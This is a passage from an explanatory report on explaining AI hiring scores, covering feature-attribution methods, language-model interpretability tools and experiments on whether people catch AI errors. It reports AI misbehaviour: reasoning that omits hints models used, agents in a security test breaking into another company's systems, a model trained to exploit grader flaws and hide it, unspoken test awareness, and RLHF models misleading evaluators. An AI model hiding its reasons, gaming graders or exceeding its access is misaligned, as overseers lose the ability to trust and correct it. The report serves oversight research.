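The bank chooses the explanation method, its settings, the comparison group and the model itself, and each choice can change the result. In one demonstration, four methods explained the same prediction about one person's income and differed markedly over which of the 12 features mattered most. In another, two models agreed on 94 percent of their predictions but could have quite different SHAP explanations even where they agreed. Bordt and colleagues argue that a complex model has no single true reason for a prediction that could be used to check these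 explanations. An outsider can reject an explanation that has nothing to do with the model, but can't show which of the many reasonable explanations is correct. The bank can therefore choose the one that suits it without stating anything false.

The argument applies most clearly to rejected applicants and regulators. It applies less clearly to recruiters, because Bordt and colleagues treat a system's developer and the organisation that uses it as one party with shared interests, and in hiring they are often separate companies. The seller and the recruiter both want good hires, so their relationship is partly cooperative. But the recruiter is also supposed to notice when the seller's product is wrong, and the seller has a commercial interest in scores that look reasonable.

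An independent examiner would need to be able to run the model to check the explanations. Bordt and colleagues argue that an examiner who can run the model should ignore the explanations and test the decisions directly, for example by comparing the scores of men and women on data the examiner has chosen. With access to the source code and training data, the examiner could run more tests but still couldn't identify a correct explanation. The same reasoning favours letting recruiters rerun the system on altered applications over showing them a fixed panel of reasons.

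### From tables to long texts

These tools transfer poorly to a screening system built on a large language model, which receives the CV as running text with no column for career gaps. The software can treat each word as a feature instead, but *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) explains that exact SHAP values require an average over every possible subset of the features. A table with 20 columns has about a million subsets, but the number for a 500-word CV has 151 digits, so the software can only sample a tiny fraction of them.

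It is also unclear what it means for a word to be absent. In a table, the software can replace an applicant's years of experience with another applicant's. With text, deleting random words from "has never led a team" mostly produces fragments that no applicant would write, and the model's scores for these fragments may have little to do with how it scores real CVs.

Krishna and colleagues included one test on text, using a small neural network of an older type that sorts sentences from news articles into four topics. They compared the 11 words that each explanation method ranked highest. For most pairs of methods, fewer than a tenth of these words held the same position in both rankings. The methods disagreed more on text than on tables, and the researchers suggest that disagreement may grow with the number of features. If so, the methods may disagree even more on a CV, which has far more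 words than a sentence. Günther and colleagues prove their results only for tables and leave text and language models to later research.

The tools also need a single number to explain, such as a score of 62, so they can't be applied directly to the paragraph of reasons below it. Software could calculate how much each word of the CV contributed to the probability of each word in the paragraph, but a 500-word CV and a 60-word paragraph would produce 30,000 contributions.

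Even accurate scores for the contributions of single words rarely amount to a reason. If "never" gets −9 and "team" gets −4, never having led a team may have counted against the applicant, but neither word expresses that alone. A career gap may not correspond to any word if the CV just lists one job that ended in 2021 and another that began in 2023.

An employer could treat each section of the CV as one feature. Six sections have only 64 subsets, so the software could test them all. The recruiter might then learn that the employment history contributed −15, but that section contains both the gap and the frequent job changes, so the recruiter still wouldn't know which of them lowered the score.

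## Tests of interpretation tools for large language models

Researchers now have several ways to inspect a large language model's internal activity, and one newer method translates it into English sentences. But a recruiter cannot dependably use any tool to find out why an applicant got a score of 62, and the most informative tools require access that employers seldom have.

### Planting a hint

The recruiter already has the paragraph of reasons that the model wrote. Nobody can compare it with the real reasons for the score, because nobody knows them. Researchers get around this by adding a cause of their own. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. If the answer changes to A, the hint probably changed it, and the researchers check whether the model's reasoning mentions the hint. This gives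 a rate of faithfulness:

(changes to the hinted answer where the reasoning mentions the hint) ÷ (all changes to the hinted answer)

Turpin and colleagues used an early version of this test in 2023. They showed models worked examples in which the correct answer was always A. The models then chose A more often on new questions and wrote plausible reasons that did not mention the pattern.

In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Anthropic ran the test on two models that write a long chain of thought before they answer. Some of the hints were correct and some were deliberately wrong. The Decoder reported how often the models mentioned a hint they had used:

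| Model | All hints | Potentially harmful hints |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 25% | 20% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 39% | 29% |

If the reasons don't mention a factor, that is weak evidence that it had no effect. For example, the two-year gap in the CV may have lowered the score of 62 even if the paragraph under the score doesn't mention it.

These rates come from early 2025 models. Anthropic has since written in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, that the test no longer works well because newer models don't follow the hints. Not everyone accepts that, and a model that ignores a professor's opinion could still react to a career gap without mentioning it.

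More recently, Lindsey reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also cited OpenAI's finding that *monitorability* fell from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, meaning roughly that a reader can learn less from the newer model's written reasoning about what it is doing. Neither finding measures the share of reasons that a hiring system omits, but both suggest that such omissions will remain a problem as models improve.

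An employer can run a hint test without special access, because it only has to send text and read the replies. It could take 200 old applications, add the line "another recruiter has already turned this applicant down", and score them again. Suppose 60 scores drop by ten points or more, and the system's reasons mention the other recruiter in 15 of those cases. The reasons would then have left out a known cause in three quarters of those cases. The employer would also have to rescore the unchanged applications, because some scores move by chance.

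### When written reasoning is informative

A chain of thought can be useful even if it is incomplete. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak et al., 2025) argues that when a task is hard enough, a model needs written reasoning as a kind of working memory, so some of what matters has to appear in the text. In 2025, OpenAI also tested whether someone reading the reasoning can predict a model's behavior, such as whether it cheats on a task. Readers of the reasoning did better than those who saw only the model's actions and final answers.

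In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's estimate that its current system for monitoring chains of thought would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in if it had been running. OpenAI made this estimate about its own system after the event, but it is plausible, because one revealing passage in a long record can be enough to raise an alarm.

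The recruiter instead needs to know the main reason for one particular score. Korbak and colleagues' argument doesn't help much here, because scoring a CV is probably not hard enough to require written reasoning. A language model can produce a number straight after reading the application, without writing down the decisive reason. The models in Anthropic's hint test didn't need to work out an answer in writing either, because the hint gave them one. They mentioned hints even less often on harder questions, but for the same reason this doesn't necessarily contradict the argument.

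The seller can test whether the written reasoning affects the score. In a similar test in 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut a model's reasoning short, or inserted a mistake into it, and checked whether the answer changed. If the screening system still gives a 62 after the seller deletes the second half of its reasoning, that half made no difference to the score.

### Reasons for either decision

Some systems produce the decision first and the reasons afterwards. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (Veldanda, 2026) studied this by telling five models the decision and asking them only to justify it. The study used 80 scenarios from hiring, medical triage, lending and the law. Each scenario had two versions that differed only in what they indicated about the person's group, mostly through the name, so the five models produced 400 pairs of explanations.

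Veldanda also asked the models to justify the opposite decision in the same scenario. Only four of the 400 pairs lack this justification, all because of technical errors. A model can therefore usually generate a justification for either rejecting or inviting the same applicant, so a fluent explanation of a score is no evidence that the score is right.

The study mainly tested whether the explanations differed between groups. Explanations about women were on average 17 words longer than those about men and contained about one more distinct reason. Explanations about people with Muslim names contained about 1.5 fewer distinct reasons than those about people with Christian names. Race and age made no significant difference to length or number of reasons. The result for religion is based on only eight scenarios, so a larger study may not reproduce it.

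Veldanda's broader claim, that explanations differ significantly on all eight measures, is less convincing. The analysis counts the size of each difference and ignores its direction, so any difference between two texts adds to the disparity. The study didn't compare explanations for two names from the same group, and those might have differed just as much. When Veldanda instructed two of the models to disregard personal characteristics, or to explain decisions equally well for everyone, the gaps in length and tone didn't shrink significantly. This would be expected if the models were mostly reacting to any change in wording.

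An employer can improve this check by swapping names within and between groups. This would be worth doing even if the scores are fair, since recruiters may give more weight to a longer explanation.

### Breaking activity into features

The other tools work on a model's *activations*, the lists of numbers that its layers compute for each piece of text. Because models seem to store many overlapping concepts in the same numbers, researchers often use a *sparse autoencoder* to separate them. This is a second, smaller network that rewrites each activation as a sum of entries from a large dictionary:

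activation ≈ baseline + f₁ × direction₁ + f₂ × direction₂ + …

Training rewards a close match and penalises the network for using many entries at once, so most f values are zero for any piece of text. Researchers call the entries *features* and name each one after reading the texts that activate it most. The recruiter would hope to find features such as "career gap" or "short time in each job".

In practice there are far too many feature activations for a person to review. The June issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) notes that even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of them, many about grammar or particular words. If an application has 800 pieces of text and 50 features are active on each, the recruiter would face 40,000 activations from a single layer.

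Anthropic's researchers tried averaging the activations over a whole message before breaking them into features. In one example, a model wrongly answered that 95 is the highest number below 100 without the digit 9. The ordinary method mostly produced features about digits and arithmetic, while the averaged version produced one for wrong answers to number puzzles. A language model acting as judge preferred the averaged features as a full description of a message 77 percent of the time. But when it had to pick the right message out of ten, it succeeded 74 percent of the time with the averaged features and 95 percent with the ordinary ones. The averaged features summarize a message better but lose detail. Anthropic describes these results as preliminary, and they come from a small open model.

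Sparse autoencoders might be unnecessary. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata presents Goodfire's case that neurons are readable as they are. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of an early image model, InceptionV1, and took this as evidence that networks mix concepts together. Cammarata reports that after ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. The evidence for language models is weaker. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and Henry notes that its figures for very large models come from preliminary audits.

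### Tracing what affects the answer

A list of active features doesn't show which of them affected the output. The "career gap" feature would be active whenever the model processes text about a gap, even if the gap had no effect on the score. An *attribution graph* estimates how strongly each feature contributed to later features and to the next piece of text. Ideally, the seller could follow a path from the dates in the CV, through "career gap", to the score of 62.

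Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, give an example of what such a graph can show. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve a sum with a calculating tool rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The graph showed that the model had already computed an answer ending in 91 while reading the question, and that this outweighed the tool's result.

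When Anthropic's researchers introduced these graphs in 2025, they reported satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Understanding one graph took a person a few hours, even for prompts of only tens of words. A job application has hundreds of words, and a recruiter may handle forty applications in an afternoon, so the graphs are far too slow for reviewing individual decisions. A seller might still use them as research tools to investigate a suspicious pattern in its scores.

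### Translating activity into text

The paper by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic is mainly about a method that describes activations in plain language without using features. The method uses two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The *verbaliser* writes a description of one activation, and the *reconstructor* estimates the original activation from that description alone. Training reduces the squared distance between the estimate and the original, so the verbaliser learns to write descriptions that preserve as much information about the activation as possible.

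The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (average squared error ÷ variance of the activations)

A value of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average activation, and 1 means it is perfect. The translators for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that a description is true or even readable. The two models could develop a private code that looks like English. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, reordered their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words. In tests where the researchers knew what information an activation should contain, the descriptions became more informative during training. On one classification test, though, the score rose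 only from 83 to 86 percent.

The descriptions also contain many false statements. For example, when the model was reading about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a specific chronicle that the text didn't mention. Statements were more often correct when they described the general theme rather than details, and when they recurred across neighbouring pieces of text rather than appearing once. The researchers therefore read the descriptions for themes and check important findings by other means. They could measure accuracy only for claims about the text the model was reading, because nobody knows the correct answers for claims about what the model was doing with that text.

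If the seller runs such a translator just before the 62 and several descriptions mention a mother returning to work, that would be worth knowing, especially if the applicant never mentioned having children. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions can reveal traits such as a user's gender or occupation when the model could infer them from the context. But even when a description shows that information is present, the model may not have used it for the score.

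To find out whether the information affected the score, the seller would have to change it and see what happens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran this kind of test on a couplet whose second line the model tended to end with "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" and related words in the description to fit "mouse", turned the original and edited descriptions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. About half the time, the model ended the line with the new animal or a word that rhymed with it. The description therefore contained something that affected the output, though editing it gave only crude control. The seller could similarly remove "mother returning to work" from the description and check whether the score rises. It would often be easier to delete the gap from the CV and run the system again, but that wouldn't show whether the gap itself had affected the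 score or the system had inferred parental leave from it.

The strongest argument for these translators is that they sometimes reveal what the model's written reasoning leaves out. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used 16 sets of test questions and tasks to look for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 represented its situation as a test. For ten of the sets, the translators' descriptions contained such signs in more than 5 percent of transcripts, and in seven of those ten the model's own text never mentioned being tested. In 50 ordinary coding conversations, the rate was 4 percent. The signs became more frequent when the researchers artificially strengthened the model's representation of being tested. They warn against treating the percentages as measures of how strongly the model "believed" anything.

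The researchers also had an AI auditor investigate why another model behaved oddly. They had trained that model to exploit known flaws in the software that graded it, and to hide this. With a translator, the auditor could sometimes find the root cause without seeing any training data, while sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. According to *We Can Now Read What Claude Is Thinking. Kind Of*, an anonymous summary of the research, the auditor succeeded 12 to 15 percent of the time with the translator and less than 3 percent without it.

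The computation required is less of an obstacle in hiring than elsewhere. The verbaliser writes about 500 tokens (words or parts of words) for each activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to translate every activation in a transcript of more than about ten thousand tokens. An application of 800 tokens is well below that limit, but translating all of it would produce 400,000 tokens for a person or another model to read. Translating only the last few activations before the score would require little computation or reading.

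A more basic difficulty is that the verbaliser is itself a large language model. It might guess at things that the activation doesn't contain, and the researchers can't trace which part of an activation led to a given statement. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (Feng, 2026) proposes a method whose results are easier to check. The translator writes example texts that should strongly activate the same pattern in the original model, and anyone who has that model can test this by running the texts through it. The examples activated 89 percent of a set of sparse autoencoder features that Feng had kept out of training. A person still has to work out what the examples have in common.

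The October issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes another tool, an improved "lens" that does not use a second language model. It applies one fixed linear calculation to a layer's activations and lists words for the concepts the layer represents. In Anthropic's tests, the lens found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than earlier versions did. Its word lists are shorter than a translator's descriptions but also much less specific.

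### Confidence and repeated answers

A recruiter who can't learn why an applicant got a 62 might settle for knowing how likely it is to be wrong. A confidence figure is *calibrated* if it matches how often the model is right, so that statements with 90 percent confidence are correct nine times out of ten. A common measure groups a model's answers by confidence and averages the gaps:

calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group) × |share correct − stated confidence|

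Suppose the screening system makes 300 factual statements about applicants. It attaches 90 percent confidence to 200 of them, and 150 of those are correct. It attaches 60 percent confidence to the other 100, and 60 of those are correct. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 15 points in the first group and zero in the second, so the calibration error is 2/3 × 15 = 10 points.

Calibration alone doesn't help an overseer. A system that is right 90 percent of the time and displays "90 percent" next to every output is perfectly calibrated, but to be useful, the figure would have to be lower for wrong outputs than for right ones.

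The simplest way to get a confidence figure is to ask the model for one. In *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), Phan and colleagues asked models for their confidence in their answers to very difficult questions written by experts. Every model in the original comparison had a calibration error of more than 70 percentage points, because the models got most answers wrong but still reported high confidence. The question writers had kept only questions that leading models failed, so the test can't show how the same models would do on job applications. In *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), Syed, Ahmed and colleagues list overconfident outputs among the failures that increase automation bias.

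Software can also use the probabilities that a model computes for each possible next piece of text. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4's probabilities were well calibrated on a multiple-choice exam, but that training the model to be an assistant made their calibration much worse. The meaning of these probabilities is also unclear when the output is a suitability score. If the model gives "62" a probability of 0.3 and "64" a probability of 0.25, this shows how close it came to writing a different number, not how likely the applicant is to do the job badly.

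A third option is to run the system several times and compare the answers. In 2024, Farquhar and colleagues grouped a model's repeated answers by meaning and found that answers were more likely to be wrong when their meanings varied a lot. For the applicant with a 62, the employer might run the system 20 times. If the scores range from 55 to 71 and the cut-off is 70, the label "not recommended" depends partly on chance, and the recruiter should review the application properly. This method needs no access to the model's internals, but 20 runs cost 20 times as much as one.

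Agreement between repeated scores can't reveal a consistent mistake. A system that always marks down career gaps will give the applicant about the same low score each time. Farquhar and colleagues say their method is meant for arbitrary errors, not systematic ones. Systematic errors may matter more in hiring, where discrimination is a main concern. The employer can look for them by changing one fact in many applications and comparing the average scores.

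### Who can use the tools

Anthropic has developed many of these tools and is cautious about them. In the December 2026 update, Lindsey writes that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic now runs monitors based on translation tools on models in use, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Those monitors look for serious misbehaviour, and an employer would need more from similar tools to justify individual rejections.

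Most employers couldn't use sparse autoencoders, attribution graphs, lenses or translators, because these tools require the model's activations. Employers or their suppliers usually reach the model through a paid interface, which doesn't provide activations. They can still use the interface to plant hints, swap names, alter CVs and repeat runs, and some interfaces also supply probabilities or a summary of the chain of thought. The model's maker could run a translator and send the result with each score, but the AI Act's rules for makers of general-purpose models don't require it.

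Even people with unusual access may not get to see a model's internals. After the Hugging Face incident, two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days investigating at OpenAI. According to Henry, they worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts and couldn't send new questions to the main model involved, a research model that OpenAI said was also unavailable to its own researchers. The reports on the incident don't mention anyone examining the model's activations.

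A seller that builds on an open model is in a better position. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released their training code and ready-made translators for several open models, and Anthropic has published its improved lens with a demonstration on the open model Qwen3.6-27B. Training a translator for another open model of similar size took a day and a half on 16 specialised processors, which a software company can afford. The company would also need staff who can tell a recurring theme from an invented detail, and a way to turn their findings into something a recruiter can use.

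For closed models, Henry suggests inspecting a proxy, a smaller open model run on the same inputs. In hiring, this proxy is doubtful because the smaller model might also give the applicant a 62, but for a different reason.

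## Experiments on whether people catch AI errors

Even if the seller had a tool that could show exactly why the applicant got a 62, the applicant would gain nothing from it if the recruiter read the explanation and then accepted the score regardless. Researchers study how people react by asking them to make decisions with advice from an AI system, some of which is wrong.

Many of these experiments measure *overall accuracy*, the share of final decisions that are right. Oversight depends more on *error catching*, the share of the system's wrong outputs that people reject. If someone working alone gets 70 of 100 cases right and the system gets 80 right, that person can reach 80 percent accuracy by accepting every output, without catching any of the system's 20 errors. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* is an extreme example because all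 the diagnostic advice in that experiment was correct, so participants had no errors to catch.

### Seeing inside a simple model

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people catch more errors when they can see how a model works. In four experiments, 3,800 people in the United States estimated the selling prices of New York apartments with the help of a simple formula. Everyone saw practically the same predicted prices, but only some saw the formula. Its shorter version added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. The formula badly overvalues apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms.

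The first experiment had 1,250 participants. When the model overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, people who could see the formula corrected the price less than people who couldn't. Another 750 people did the same task with prices scaled down to typical American levels, with the same result. People who saw the shorter formula were better at predicting the model's output but worse at correcting its mistake.

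In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, and the disadvantage disappeared. In the fourth, with 800 people, some participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Those who saw the warning corrected the price more than those who didn't, and being able to see the formula no longer made much difference. As before, people who saw no warning corrected the price less when they could see the formula. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment itself.

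A screening system could show a similar warning when an applicant's career is unlike those in the seller's tests, without anyone having to explain the score. The warning would have to be selective, because on ordinary apartments participants would have been more accurate on average if they had accepted the model's price.

### Explanations that raise agreement

Several earlier studies had found that people make better decisions when an AI system explains its advice. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that in those studies the system alone was more accurate than people using it. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51 percent of the time, people with the system 75 percent, and the system alone 87 percent. The explanations may have helped only by making people agree more often with a system that was more accurate than they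 were.

The researchers therefore chose tasks on which the system was about as accurate as the participants. They recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from an American law school admission test. About 100 people completed each version of each task. Those with AI help saw the system's answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation was usually highlighted words that LIME had identified as influential.

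On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82 percent of the time and the system 84 percent. Together they reached 89 percent when people saw only the answer and the confidence figure, and 88 percent when people also saw an explanation of the recommended answer. The difference between the last two figures was not significant, and explanations didn't significantly improve overall accuracy on the other tasks either.

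Bansal and colleagues also separated the cases by whether the system was right, which comes closer to measuring error catching. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the recommended answer raised people's accuracy when the system was right and lowered it when the system was wrong. On the book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by 5 percent when the system was wrong. Most people could see the system's mistakes there without help, and the researchers suggest that this taught them to trust it less. Two of the three tasks therefore fit the common summary of this study, that explanations increase agreement whether or not the advice is right.

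The logic questions are the closest to the recruiter's situation. Their explanations were short written arguments, and when the system chose a wrong answer, the argument for it was one that a researcher had written in the same confident tone. A language model can also write a confident argument for a score of 62, even if that score is wrong. Better explanations might not solve the problem, since explanations from a human expert did not significantly outperform the automated ones on the reviews.

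The researchers also tried showing arguments for both answers when the system's confidence was low. People then agreed with the system less often, but their overall accuracy didn't improve significantly. A recruiter who doubts an applicant's score, for example, still has to work out whether to invite them.

### Explanations that make checking cheap

People may accept wrong answers because checking them takes too much effort. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) tested this with 340 people who had to find which of four possible exits led out of a maze. An AI system suggested an exit and was right 80 percent of the time. Half the participants also saw a highlighted path to that exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the path ran through a wall.

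The experiment measured error catching by how often people accepted a wrong suggestion. In small mazes, the highlighted path made no difference because people could easily solve these themselves. In medium-sized mazes, any benefit was too small to establish. In the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong suggestions and were more accurate overall.

The researchers then gave 170 more people the same kind of path, written as a list of directions such as "left, up, right, up". In mazes of every size, these people accepted wrong suggestions about as often as people who had no explanation. The directions contained the same information as the highlighted path but took much more work to follow.

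The result supports Fok and Weld's argument that explanations help when they let people verify an answer. It also suggests that a screening system should mark the line in the CV behind each factual claim, because a recruiter is more likely to check a claim about a driving licence if the evidence is easy to find. The suitability score is harder to check, because nothing in the CV would expose a wrong score the way the wall exposed a wrong suggestion. Vasconcelos and colleagues also made sure that every wrong suggestion came with a visible fault, whereas a real explanation of a wrong answer may not show one.

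### Clinicians given wrong advice

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states. According to The Hospitalist, 226 of them saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw predictions alone. Each participant read descriptions of nine patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

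Jabbour and colleagues found that showing clinicians a standard model's predictions with explanations raised their diagnostic accuracy by 4.4 percentage points over their baseline. Predictions from a systematically biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, and adding explanations did not reverse the drop. The study measured accuracy rather than error detection, but the drop shows that clinicians often failed to reject bad advice.

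The explanations highlighted the parts of an image that had influenced the model. For the biased models, these parts were plainly irrelevant to the diagnosis. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of a model that relied on low bone density in patients over 80. Clinicians were therefore shown evidence of the fault, but they may not have looked at it closely, or may not have realised what it implied about the prediction.

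In another 2023 experiment, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to sort 50 mammograms into the standard categories for how suspicious a finding is. The radiologists believed that the suggested categories came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports how often the radiologists chose the right category:

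| Radiologists' experience | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

This measures how well people catch errors, and even the most experienced group corrected fewer than half the wrong suggestions. The drop probably overstates the harm compared with having no AI, because correct suggestions may have raised the figures in the middle column. The EDPS cites the experiment when it suggests showing confidence levels and training people in a system's strengths and limits. Both ideas are sensible, but the experiment didn't test them.

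Experience also mattered in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, where nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans that the AI had wrongly marked as showing an aneurysm, inexperienced readers gave the rating "unremarkable" 19 times out of 30 without the AI but 7 times with it. Moderately experienced readers gave that rating 18 times without the AI and 14 times with it, while very experienced readers gave it 19 times in both conditions. The groups were very small, so the exact figures mean little, but the pattern matches the mammogram experiment.

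Experience may protect recruiters less, because radiologists can often find out later whether a suspicious mark was cancer and recruiters rarely get such feedback.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* also found that explanations added little. In its experiment, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans and were right 82.5 percent of the time alone, 87.7 percent with AI predictions, and 88.5 percent when a heat map accompanied the prediction. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant. These figures measure overall accuracy, so they don't show how many of the system's errors the surgeons caught.

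### Hiring and lending professionals

The experiment closest to the recruiter's job comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023.

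The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public to serve as applicants whose performance was known. Each person did two tasks, one standing in for a job and the other for a loan. In the first, they added up numbers for five minutes. In the second, they received money to invest and decided how much of the proceeds to pay back. The researchers used the results to train AI systems to predict who would do well.

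The researchers built a "generic" and a "fair" system for each of the two settings. The generic systems used gender, nationality, age, education, income and an interview score. Both strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The fair systems did not receive gender or nationality and were about 84.5 percent accurate, compared with about 91.5 percent for the generic ones. The researchers measured accuracy without separate test data, so these figures may be too high.

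Each professional then chose between two applicants 12 times. Their pay depended on how one of the applicants they had chosen performed. Of the professionals, 460 had no AI, 474 had a fair system and 477 had a generic one. Those with AI saw an overall grade for each applicant and a grade for every characteristic, based on LIME. The researchers told the generic group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate, and told the fair group that relying on the system would ensure that they did not.

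The professionals followed the discriminatory systems as readily as the fair ones, but they didn't follow either very much. When a system clearly graded one applicant higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. They earned no more than the group without AI, although most would have earned significantly more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take advice from software, and say they did not observe automation bias.

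The Commission's accounts of the result can sound contradictory, but both fit the data. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) emphasises that overseers were just as likely to follow either kind of system. According to an earlier EU Policy Lab article, they "largely ignored AI advice".

Weak advice still changed who was chosen. Professionals without AI tended to favour women over men. This preference disappeared with a fair system, while a generic system led to discrimination against women and also disadvantaged Italian applicants. A system can have this effect even if users don't always follow its advice. If it turns one decision in 20 against a woman, that affects 50 in every 1,000 decisions.

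The discrimination was visible in the display. In the researchers' example, "male" has two plus signs beside it and "female" has two minus signs. The professionals had both the reason for the grade and a warning, but the advice still influenced them. The experiment can't show whether the explanations helped or hurt, because everyone who had AI advice also had explanations. But like the experiment with biased medical models, it shows that displaying an objectionable reason does not ensure that people reject the output.

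The paper also concludes that people overrode the fair systems to suit their own preferences, but the evidence for this is mixed. People's stated preferences affected their choices to the same extent in all three groups, including the one without AI, so the fair systems don't seem to have increased the influence of prejudice.

The design made good oversight difficult because the professionals couldn't read full CVs, talk to applicants or test them, and they earned money for picking high performers, not for being fair. In later interviews, 13 participants described putting their company's interests before their own view of fairness. Participants also asked for clearer guidance on when to override a system and for feedback on whether decisions had turned out well.

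### When the system writes its own case

Most of these systems produced a score, label or price, and the researchers added the explanation. But a language model writes an argument for its own answer, and people tend to find such arguments convincing. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) asked people to estimate the probability that models' answers to factual questions were correct. People overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the models' usual explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate.

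Steyvers and colleagues then changed the wording of the explanations to reflect how confident the model was in each answer. This made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The method works only if the model's confidence helps predict whether its answer is right, which is doubtful for a suitability score.

An AI's expressions of uncertainty can also change people's decisions. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with a first-person phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less and were more accurate overall. The improvement seems to have come from accepting fewer wrong answers, though people still accepted some. Impersonal phrases such as "it's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

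In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues tested how explanations and sources affected 308 people's reliance on a system's answers. Explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the system gave sources or when the explanation contained inconsistencies. This suggests that recruiters benefit from text they can check against the CV or against another part of the same text. A visible chain of thought gives them more places to find a contradiction, but its length alone can raise their confidence.

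A common way of training language models, which rewards them for answers that human evaluators prefer, may make their errors harder to catch. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) trained models this way, without instructing them to mislead anyone, and gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether an answer was correct. After the training, the share of wrong answers that people accepted as correct rose by 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and by 18 points on programming tasks, although the models had not become better at the tasks.

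Doctors can miss errors in fluent text even when they are responsible for it. Biro and colleagues (2025) had 20 primary care doctors answer patient messages in a simulated medical records system, using drafts from a language model. The researchers had put errors in four of the drafts. The doctors missed about two thirds of these errors on average, and sent between 35 and 45 percent of the faulty drafts unchanged. The study is small, but it measures error catching directly, and the doctors were fully qualified to correct the drafts.

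Studies of overall accuracy can't replace tests of whether people catch AI errors. In *ChatGPT Influence on Medical Decision-Making, Bias, and Equity* (2023), Goh, Bunning and colleagues asked 50 doctors to reconsider their decisions about a patient with chest pain after reading advice from GPT-4. Their main measure was whether the decisions followed medical guidelines. A doctor could score better by accepting good advice, without ever having to recognise bad advice.

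The models in these experiments are now several generations old. Newer models make fewer mistakes on such questions, but their remaining mistakes may be harder for people to notice.

### What holds across experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. Each had measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well they did together. To compare different tasks, the researchers used a standardised difference called Hedges' g, which is roughly:

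g = (average performance together − average performance of the comparison) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely individual results are spread. A g of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.8 large.

| Comparison | Average g |
|---|---|
| Together, against people alone | 0.64 |
| Together, against whichever was better alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better alone | 0.46 |
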